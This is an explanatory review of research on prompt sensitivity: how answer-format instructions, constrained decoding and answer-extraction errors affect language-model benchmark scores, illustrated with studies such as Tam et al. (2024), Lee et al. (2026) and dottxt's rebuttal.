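# Do answer-format instructions lower the scores of stronger language models? Prompt sensitivity and the measurement of capability

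## How a benchmark turns a model's answer into a score

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and track what AI can do. Besides the question, a benchmark prompt usually specifies a required form for the answer, called the *answer format*. This may be a single letter, a few words, or an object in JSON (a notation with named fields that programs use to exchange data). A *free-form answer* has no required form and usually includes the reasoning.

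Changing the answer format often changes a model's score, even though the question stays the same. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about how answers are scored. Scoring is easiest to understand by following one question from start to finish.

### The question and its prompt

MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks which structure in the body collects urine, with the options bladder, kidney, ureter and urethra. The benchmark stores the question, the options and the answer key, which here is A. These stored items can contain errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) documents small translation mistakes in German versions of mathematics problems that change the answers models give. If a model correctly solves a mistranslated problem, its answer may not match the key.

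A program next places the question in a *prompt template*, the fixed wording that surrounds every question in the test. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, used a template that asks for the correct option, adds "Respond with only the letter", prints the question with its labelled options and ends in "Answer:". When they numbered the options 1 to 4 instead of lettering them A to D, and adjusted the instruction to match, the MMLU score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from 47% to 81%. They ran compressed versions of their models and gave the largest ones only about 700 questions, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Researchers use the term *prompt sensitivity* for a change in score that occurs when the prompt changes but the question stays the same.

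The smaller Phi-3 model is a clearer case, scoring 0.03% with letters and 64% with numbers. Blind guessing would give 25%, so 0.03% cannot measure what the model knows about anatomy. Its replies were almost never in the form that the scorer accepted. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, Lim and Lim counted how often each model replied with one of the permitted labels. This is a simple version of the *compliance rate*, the share of answers in which a model follows the format instruction. Phi-3's rate was 0.01% with letters and 97% with numbers.

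### Generating the answer

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end. A *base model*, trained only to continue text, might follow the urine question with another quiz question. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow instructions, which is why a format instruction has much effect. But this training does not make labels interchangeable. Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the spread between label styles in only five.

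Format instructions fall into three kinds: structure, answer only, and length limits.

A structure instruction asks for JSON, XML or some other markup. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) used structures with a reasoning field before the answer field, so the models could still reason before committing to an answer. Structure instructions also tend to be long. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared a 1,774-character JSON instruction with an 82-character free-form prompt. The JSON instruction required a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach and verified steps, so the two prompts differed greatly in the content they requested as well as in format. Fan therefore added a third prompt that requests the same content in ordinary prose. Other benchmarks ask for very little structure. The template in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning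 Language Models?* (2025) lets the model think step by step and fixes only the closing phrase, "the answer is (X)".

Software can enforce a structure as well as request it. In *constrained decoding*, a program checks every candidate token against a grammar, sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "The", 0.2 to "A" and 0.1 to "B", and the grammar permits only option letters. The probability of "The" falls to zero, and those of "A" and "B" rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The output is now certain to have the right form, but if "The" would have begun the model's working, the model has had to answer without that working.

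Answer-only instructions, such as Lim and Lim's, forbid *visible reasoning*, the working a model writes before its result (also known as chain of thought). Length limits leave less room for it. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tried both on 115 problems, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Large models wrote a median of 197 tokens without a limit, 78 under the word limit and 57 when asked for the answer alone, so the instruction to give no reasoning was at best partly effective. The word limit *raised* the large models' accuracy by 26 points. Hakim had picked the problems because small models beat large ones on them, which left the large models a lot of room to improve, but the result does show that a shorter answer need not be worse.

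### Why written steps help

There is still good reason to expect shorter answers to hurt performance on some questions. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many steps a model can complete in one pass when each step needs the result of the one before. To go further, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) bases its proofs about the limits of unaided transformers on this fact. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under its assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size *T*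 can.

These theorems concern what is possible in principle, and real benchmark questions might be too easy for the limit to matter. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the model Qwen-2.5-32B got 39.9% right when it had to answer within 32 tokens and 93.8% when it could write out its steps. On MMLU, the same change raised its score only from 82.0% to 84.4%. On a set of competition problems sorted by the number of equations involved, the gap grew with complexity. From the simplest group to the most complex, direct answers fell from 45.5% correct to 15.4%, while answers with steps fell from 88.3% to 82.7%. The two conditions also differ in total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from that of writing out steps. The cause hardly matters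 to a benchmark designer, because either way an instruction to reply with one letter may barely affect the score on the urine question but lower it by tens of points on arithmetic.

That holds for models that do all their working in the visible answer. Many recent models also have *hidden thinking*, a separate stage of reasoning before the visible answer. An answer-only instruction then restricts the visible answer but not the reasoning, so a format that makes one model fail at arithmetic may not affect another model, or the same model with thinking switched on. *Two-pass generation* similarly separates reasoning from formatting by letting the model answer freely, then using a second request to put that answer into the required format.

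Evaluation software also caps the number of tokens in an answer, so an answer in a wordy format can be cut off before it reaches the final result. Fan attributes much of one model's drop in score under JSON to this.

### Extracting and marking it

After the model chooses the bladder, a scoring program must find that answer in the output and compare it with the key, a step known as *answer extraction*. Lim and Lim required the reply to match the label exactly, so "A. Bladder" would score zero. Most scorers instead search for a pattern, such as the words "answer is" followed by a letter.

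Patterns fail in ways that are hard to see from the final score. An early draft of Kurtulush's study reported that step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on MMLU. The scorer took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, so it read A from any reply that discussed the options in order, whatever the reply concluded. When Kurtulush rewrote the scorer to look for the last "Answer" marker, the apparent loss of accuracy disappeared. That error penalised longer, freer answers, but others penalise formatted ones. Lee and colleagues found a scorer that rejected "10%" in a JSON field because the key had "10". Language matters too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* examined a number extractor that treats the full stop as the decimal mark, whereas French and German writers use a comma.

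When the program finds no answer, it usually marks the response wrong. Such failures can be rare, as in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), where the program could not extract an option from 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice responses. But they may cluster in particular models. In *ABCD* (2026), the main search pattern found an answer in over 95% of outputs for most models, but in 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. A second language model can mark the answers instead, but *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* abandoned that method for its multiple-choice questions after a human check showed that the model's marking was too generous.

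Some evaluations avoid extraction by generating no text. They read the model's probabilities for the permitted answers at the point where its reply would begin, and rescale them to add up to one. This always produces a number, even if the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave models a quoted multiple-choice item and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with five numbers to choose from. On one item, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A, because it was about to answer the quoted item first. The five numbers together received about five trillionths of the probability, which the scorer rescaled into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance.

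### Format cost and how to test it

Once every answer has a mark, the effect of a format is a subtraction:

format cost = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy under the required format

The unit is percentage points, and a positive value means the format lowered the score. Lee and colleagues call this quantity the "format tax".

A difference between two scores may be luck, especially when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' did. Two free-form runs of the same model would then also disagree on some questions. Because both conditions use the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. Take an invented test of 500 questions:

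| | Right when formatted | Wrong when formatted |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when free-form** | 360 | 40 |
| **Wrong when free-form** | 20 | 80 |

Free-form accuracy is 400/500, or 80%, and formatted accuracy is 380/500, or 76%. The format cost is 4 points. The 440 questions with the same result both times contribute nothing to that difference, so McNemar's test sets them aside and looks at the other 60. If the format made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

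(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 ≈ 6.7

This split has a p-value of about 0.01, so if the format had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one test in a hundred. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and treated 80% and 76% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, p would have been about 0.13, and the drop would have looked like noise.

The number of questions matters as much as the size of the drop in score. Most of Fan's benchmarks have 100 questions. At that size, the counts in the example would be 8 and 4, and the same 4-point drop would give a statistic of 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.25. A finding of "no significant effect" on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence that a format doesn't lower scores. Running many tests creates the opposite risk, because even when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will pass the usual threshold of 0.05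 by luck. Kurtulush ran 15 tests and lowered the threshold to 0.0033. One result that met this threshold was a smaller Qwen model's gain from written steps on MMLU, where the model got 80 questions right only with steps and 44 only without (p = 0.0016).

McNemar's test uses the scorer's marks as they are, so a statistically significant drop in score could come from questions the model got wrong or from answers the scorer misread. Researchers dispute whether the drop reflects a real loss of accuracy, where in the process it arises, and whether it shrinks or grows as models become more capable. Lee and colleagues, following work by Tam and colleagues in 2024, hold that the request for a format itself makes many models reason worse. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, give reason to suspect the scorer instead, because pattern matching confuses the ability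 to solve a problem with compliance with a format. Fan holds that the loss is real but confined to models working near the limit of what they can do. The remaining view is that better instruction-following itself causes the drop, because a model that does exactly what a prompt asks will also follow an instruction that hurts its answer.

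## The view that required formats lower accuracy

Software that calls a language model usually needs the answer in a fixed structure, such as JSON, so that it can extract specific fields. Researchers who think this requirement lowers accuracy have given the same models the same questions with and without a request for JSON, and found lower accuracy with the request on many tasks that take several steps of reasoning. In principle, the request should not affect the content of the answer, since the model can reason as before and then format the result as JSON.

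### The 2024 experiments

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were solving GSM8K word problems, joining the last letters of a list of words, and working out where objects end up after a series of swaps. In the classification tasks, the models chose from a fixed set of options, such as 49 possible diseases for a patient.

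They compared free-form answers with answers produced under three format requirements of increasing strictness. The loosest was two-pass generation. The second told the model to reply in JSON, XML or YAML (another notation for named fields), with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest was "JSON mode", a setting in which the provider's software guarantees valid JSON. They averaged results over nine versions of each prompt to reduce the influence of any one wording, and used another language model to extract the answers.

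Two-pass answers scored almost the same as free-form ones. The instruction was often much more costly, as these GSM8K results show (all in %):

| Model | Free-form | "Reply in JSON" | JSON with prescribed fields | Unreadable JSON answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |

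Asking only for JSON made little difference to three of the four models. Prescribing the fields led to large drops in three models, but invalid JSON may account for much of the drop in two of them. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, and 60% of its JSON answers were unreadable (last column). Llama's drop was also close to its share of unreadable answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no unreadable answers, so invalid JSON cannot explain its drop. It also cannot explain Llama's result on the last-letter task, where accuracy fell from 70% to 28% and only 0.15% of answers were unreadable.

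JSON mode produced the most extreme result, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the last-letter task from 57% to 2%. Tam and colleagues found that this happened because the model put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it had to answer before working through the problem.

On some classification tasks, stricter formats raised accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right disease 42% of the time in free-form answers, 60% when told to use JSON and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduces errors in choosing one.

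The losses were also smaller with a newer model and a newer way of enforcing the format. GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% on GSM8K in free form and 91.7% when the software enforced a full schema (a specification of the fields and their types). On the last-letter task it scored higher with the schema, 86.1% against 83.1%. Scores varied by about three to four points from prompt to prompt, so both differences are weak evidence that the schema affected accuracy. The software company dottxt objected in the same year that the comparison was unfair.

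### Separating the request from its enforcement

A drop in accuracy in JSON mode could come from the format instruction in the prompt or from the software that enforces the format. Lee and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate these two effects.

They tested ten models. Six were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The other four were closed models, which their developers offer only as an online service. The four tasks were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each), ZebraLogic (500 puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house) and WritingBench (500 open-ended writing tasks). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers.

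Lee and colleagues used a prompt containing only the task as the free-form baseline. To get formatted answers, they added a formal description of the structure, some worked examples, or both, and ran each of these three prompts with and without constrained decoding. Comparing the baseline with a formatted prompt run without constrained decoding shows how much asking for the format lowers accuracy. Turning on constrained decoding for the same prompt shows how much further enforcing the format lowers it.

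The researchers gave credit for a correct answer even if its structure was broken, so a missing bracket would not count as a reasoning error. On MATH-500, however, their first scoring program missed many correct answers because of the markup around them. When they replaced it with a language model that checked each answer against the key, the average accuracy loss from required formats on that test fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from faulty scoring.

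Across the six open-weight models and three reasoning tasks, there are 144 comparisons with the free-form baseline, one for each combination of model, task, format and decoder setting. The difference was significant by McNemar's test in 76 of them, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, split between losses and gains. The comparisons are not fully independent, because all eight for a given model and task use the same free-form run, and an unusually lucky run would make all eight look like losses. But this is very unlikely to happen for most of the models and tasks at once.

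The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where 40 of 48 comparisons showed a significant loss, followed by ZebraLogic with 26. GPQA had only seven significant differences, counting both losses and gains, but its 198 questions are too few to detect any but large differences. The table gives averages over the three reasoning tasks in percentage points, with negative values indicating gains.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Format cost, request only | Format cost, request and constrained decoding |
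|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

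Among the open-weight models, most of the drop in accuracy came from requesting the format. With the fullest prompt, which had both the description and the examples, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found some significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these the effect was present before any enforcement, and in the other three it appeared only with constrained decoding.

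Difficulty with the syntax does not seem to explain the models' lower accuracy. Constrained decoding, in which software enforces the syntax, raised the compliance rate from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers. Most of the loss also remained when the prompt included both the description and the examples.

### What blocking tokens does to the probabilities

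Earlier explanations had mostly blamed constrained decoding, and there is a mathematical reason to suspect it. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token, constrained decoding changes it to *p′*:

p′(token) = p(token) / α if the grammar permits the token, and 0 if it does not

Here α is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens at that step. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete valid answer of *T* tokens:

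P′(answer) = P(answer) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

The product in the denominator differs from answer to answer, so the rule changes how likely valid answers are relative to each other. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the problem with 17 valid strings to which a model assigns equal probability. An example is a model that writes five binary digits at random, with a grammar that permits only 00000 and every string beginning with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should come up 1/17 of the time. Under constrained decoding, the model begins with 0 half the time, and the grammar then permits only zeros. As a result, 00000 comes up half the time and each of the other strings 1/32 of the time.

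This happens because the software checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid string, and 0 and 1 both can. To keep the model's own proportions, it would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid string, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) sets out formally. Park and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that chance in 2024, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that their method can take thousands of samples to start converging. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick were among Park's co-authors, so their later finding that the decoder matters little goes against their earlier line of work.

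Reddy and colleagues think the damage builds up over the course of an answer. A model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 would naturally begin with words, and it gives an opening brace almost no probability. The software forces the brace, then the quotation marks and the field name, so the model reaches the answer field after text it would almost never have written. In their example, it filled in 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then the JSON, it gave 14 a probability close to one. However, the example doesn't isolate the effect of the forced tokens, because the required structure had only an answer field and the draft also gave the model room to do the algebra.

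Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Each α is at most 1, so dividing by their product can never make a valid answer less likely, including the correct answer if the grammar permits it. In the binary example, every valid string had a 1 in 32 chance without constraints and has at least that chance with them. Constrained decoding therefore cannot lower accuracy when the prompt and reasoning are fixed.

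The proof treats an answer in the wrong format as a wrong answer. Its guarantee therefore does not hold for a scorer like that of Lee and colleagues, which also accepts "x is 14" in plain words, an answer that constrained decoding rules out. Nor does it hold when the reasoning itself has to fit the grammar, because the software may then steer the model towards better or worse reasoning. In tests on eleven open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. They attribute most of the apparent loss to differences in prompts and formats, which agrees with Lee and colleagues about where the loss arises.

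Enforcing a format through the decoder can still lower accuracy for some models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also tested requesting and enforcing a format separately, using 200 GSM8K questions and three models, with five runs per condition. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for a model from OpenAI, and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 80.5% to 55.2%.

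Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a similar loss in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had to turn requests into calendar entries. The prompt asked for the same JSON object whether or not the format was enforced by restricting which tokens the model could produce, and every output was valid in both conditions. Accuracy was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes when the user asked for 30. A lack of room for reasoning can't easily explain the loss, because the model did well with the same JSON format when its tokens weren't restricted.

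The data from Lee and colleagues contain such cases too. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points on MATH-500 when asked for JSON and 22.8 when the software also enforced it. Their conclusion about the decoder holds on average across the six models, but a developer could not rely on it for a model outside that group.

### Shorter answers and missing steps

If the request alone lowers accuracy, it must change what the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared the lengths of formatted and free-form answers to the same question, using about 110,000 pairs. The formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in free form, the formatted answer was wrong least often when the two answers were about equally long. It was wrong more than 40% of the time when the format had shortened or lengthened the answer most.

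Proponents of this view infer that the format request shortens or redirects the visible reasoning, and that answers go wrong as a result. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but it would also appear if the difficulty of the question caused the changes in both length and answer. Hard questions tend to have long responses, whose length can vary a great deal, and a model that is unsure of an answer may well give a different one on a second try.

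Many of the changes are due to random variation, because the software sampled one answer per question at a high randomness setting. Without constrained decoding, 24.1% of answers that were correct in free form became wrong in the required format. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so this was about 15 questions in every 100. But overall accuracy fell by only about four points, so roughly 11 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right.

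There is independent evidence that models do worse without written steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", faces much the same limit that Li and colleagues established for transformers that answer at once, because it has only a fixed number of tokens in which to work.

A model that must answer "yes" or "no" straight away probably cannot decide, in general, whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. It could do so only if two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. A suitable transformer can solve the problem if it may write out intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a wider grammar, which permits reasoning followed by an answer in the required form, restores this ability. The model can then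 do the same computation as before and still end with a valid answer.

The theorem strongly supports the view for answer-only formats. It does not apply to JSON with a free-text reasoning field, because that field makes the set of possible outputs infinite. All the formats Lee and colleagues used had such a field, so the accuracy losses they reported need another explanation, such as models writing less in the field than they would have written without a required format.

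Banerjee and colleagues turned their construction into a working method, also called CRANE. The model writes freely until it produces a marker such as "<<". The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model writes freely again. They tested it on word problems in which letters replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 29% of the problems with constrained decoding throughout, 29% with free step-by-step reasoning and 38% with CRANE. The share of badly formed formulas fell from 18% with free reasoning to 6% with CRANE.

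Their experiment also included answers with neither constraints nor reasoning. For eight of the nine models, these scored within two points of constrained answers, and for the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B, the constraint improved accuracy. Constrained answers scored 0 to 8 points lower than unconstrained step-by-step reasoning. On these problems, then, constrained decoding lowered accuracy only because it left out the reasoning steps.

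Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, limited the length of answers without requiring a structure such as JSON. They tested 30 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 with a fixed token budget. Shortly before the budget ran out, their software interrupted the model with "Time's Up!" and the start of a sentence giving the final answer. The model had to complete that sentence within 25 tokens. They chose interruption because models often fail to follow a length limit in the prompt.

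Qwen2.5-32B solved 95.9% of the GSM8K problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 56.3% with 150 and 36.2% with 50. With 150 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved only 39.0%, while the 7-billion one solved 48.1%, although the larger model scored higher without a tight limit. Sun and colleagues point out that the larger model writes longer solutions, so the limit cuts them off at an earlier stage.

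Models trained to reason at length can be especially vulnerable to output constraints. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72% to 53%. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 79% using an average of fewer than 400 tokens.

Interrupting a model is harsher than asking it for a short answer, because the model may have used its tokens setting out the problem. Sun and colleagues also tried prompting models to give a quick answer first and check it afterwards. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-32B solved 88.8% of the problems within 150 tokens, compared with 56.3% when it worked step by step. Much of the loss therefore came from how the model used its tokens, and a model prompted for a short answer can keep most of its accuracy on problems of this kind. This may also be why Hakim's word limit did not harm large models.

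### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with reasoning, a model that finishes reasoning before formatting its answer should lose little accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of getting the open-weight models to do this.

Two-pass generation was significantly more accurate than a single formatted pass in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly less accurate in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. MATH-500 benefited most, with improvements in 19 of 24 combinations.

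On GPQA, the two-pass answers of Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 7 and 8 points higher than the same models' free-form answers, which is more than a step that only copies out an answer should gain. The second request repeated the question, so the models could work through it again. It may also have produced a readable letter where the scorer had failed to extract one from the free-form answer. Either way, two-pass generation probably recovers somewhat less of the accuracy lost to the required format than the raw gains suggest.

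Two-pass generation can also fail when the model cannot handle the format. When the prompt described a LaTeX structure without showing an example, Qwen3-8B scored 31 points below its free-form result on ZebraLogic in a single pass and 36 points below in two passes. When the prompt included examples, the model lost about 10 points in a single pass and none in two passes.

The other method was hidden thinking, with the format request in the prompt from the start. This significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and significantly worsened 11. On MATH-500 it improved 22 of the 24 combinations and worsened none, but on ZebraLogic it improved 13 and worsened 8.

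Thinking makes many models more accurate in any format, so the fair comparison is between formatted and free-form answers that both used thinking. In that comparison, required formats lowered accuracy by an average of at most 3 points for any model on any task. The most convincing example is Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, where thinking raised free-form accuracy from 84.4% to 93.7% and reduced the loss from a required format from about 7 points to almost zero. The result for Olmo 3 7B on ZebraLogic is less informative because thinking lowered its free-form accuracy from 69.3% to 51.7%, leaving less accuracy to lose.

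The required format seems to have had little effect on the hidden reasoning. Some questions led to longer reasoning than others, and these differences were similar with and without a required format (a correlation of 0.72). Less than 3% of the sentences in the hidden stage concerned formatting. This supports the idea that a format request lowers accuracy through its effect on the visible working, since the same request did little harm when the working was done in the hidden stage.

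Reddy and colleagues report similar gains from a version of two-pass generation that uses constrained decoding to enforce the structure in the second pass. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 32.9% when decoding was constrained from the first token. Answers counted as accurate only if they were both correct and valid.

Writing is a harder test for this explanation. Lee and colleagues had five models write texts in LaTeX, and another language model rated the results out of 100. The LaTeX texts scored between 5 and 16 points lower than free-form texts. To check whether the markup itself had lowered the ratings, they removed it and had the judge rate the prose alone, but the losses remained about the same size. Two-pass generation reduced the losses to between 0.5 and 7 points. Hidden thinking did not help, and for several models the loss grew,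 possibly because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem in advance but still has to compose an essay sentence by sentence inside the LaTeX document.

### The models that lost almost nothing

Lee and colleagues report an exception to their finding. Without constrained decoding, three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did slightly better on average with a required format. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points, much like the open-weight models. The developers do not publish how they trained these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from practice with structured output, better training in general or scale.

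The averages make the exception look slightly broader than it is, because a large gain on one task can hide small losses on others. GPT-5.4 nano gained between 7 and 14 points on ZebraLogic, depending on the format, but lost an average of one to two points on each of the other two tasks. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast had solved only in a required format. Most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors, and the template seems to have helped the models work through the clues more methodically.

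Olmo 3.1 32B, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern. Required formats lowered its average score by only 0.9 points, but its score fell by about 4 points on MATH-500 and rose by about as much on ZebraLogic. In free form, 16% of its answers to the ZebraLogic puzzles were guesses without any reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented that.

Enforcing a format could still sharply lower the accuracy of a model that otherwise tolerated formats. When the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation. Its accuracy on the same test did not fall when the software enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

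All four closed models are small or inexpensive versions, and the sample is too small to show that newer models in general are unaffected. And Fan found a large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether base models would react differently.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) suggests that asking for JSON still changes what newer closed models say, even on questions with no correct answer. The study used open questions such as "Pick a word" and measured how unexpected each model's choices were. The average fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, meaning the choices became more predictable. The drop was 0.65 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8, though Claude's choices were already among the most predictable in ordinary chat.

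## The view that the loss is mostly a measurement error

A required format can lower a model's score without making the model worse at the task. The prompt that asks for JSON may leave out something the free-form prompt explains, or the scoring program may miss a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. Some researchers think faults like these account for most of the reported losses. When they reran earlier experiments with better prompts and rescored old answers with more careful programs, much of the apparent loss disappeared.

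### The dispute over the 2024 prompts

Dottxt (.txt), which sells constrained-decoding software, published the first detailed objection to the 2024 experiments on its engineering blog in November 2024. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its rerun used Outlines, a constrained-decoding library that its chief executive co-wrote, according to AI Engineer's *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*. But it also released its code, and its main complaints are about prompts and outputs that Tam and colleagues had made public.

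In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt focuses on the last-letter task, where Llama 3 8B had scored about 70% in free form and under 10% in JSON mode. The free-form prompt gave the model a template with a place for its reasoning and a closing phrase for the answer. The JSON-mode prompt told it to think step by step and then "use the tool", but did not mention JSON or name any fields. Kurt argues that a person could not have worked out what to write from this prompt.

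That complaint applies to JSON mode but not to the milder condition, in which the prompt asked for JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. Tam and colleagues deliberately chose this simple structure and varied the field names so that the result would not depend on one wording. Llama's score still fell to 28% in this condition.

Kurt also examined the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the answer in each output. Kurt scored one set of Llama's recorded free-form answers in three ways. A search for the exact phrase specified in the prompt missed replies such as "The answer is e-S-S-E" and gave 35% accuracy. Claude gave 57%, and a more flexible set of search patterns gave 61%. The outputs were the same each time, so the 26-point difference came from the scoring alone.

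This is a vivid example of measurement error, but it doesn't weaken the original finding. If Claude missed some correct free-form answers, a better scorer would raise the free-form score and make the reported loss larger. (Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after seeing which answers the strict one had missed, so 61% may be slightly generous.)

Kurt then reran the task with the same Llama model. The plain-text prompt kept its original wording, but its worked example now had four names, like the test questions, instead of two. The new JSON prompt explained the task, described both fields and included a solved example. Kurt tried each prompt with and without constrained decoding:

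| Prompt | Accuracy without constrained decoding (%) | Accuracy with constrained decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66 | 68 |
| JSON | 73 | 77 |

With a good prompt, Llama did at least as well in JSON as it had in the original free-form test, so asking for JSON does not necessarily cause the sharp drop that Tam and colleagues reported.

Kurt goes further and concludes that structure improves performance, but these results can't establish that. The test has 150 questions, so the rise from 73% to 77% is about six more correct answers. In a paired comparison, that gain would be statistically significant only if constrained decoding had turned no correct answers into wrong ones. The gains on the other two tasks were one and three points.

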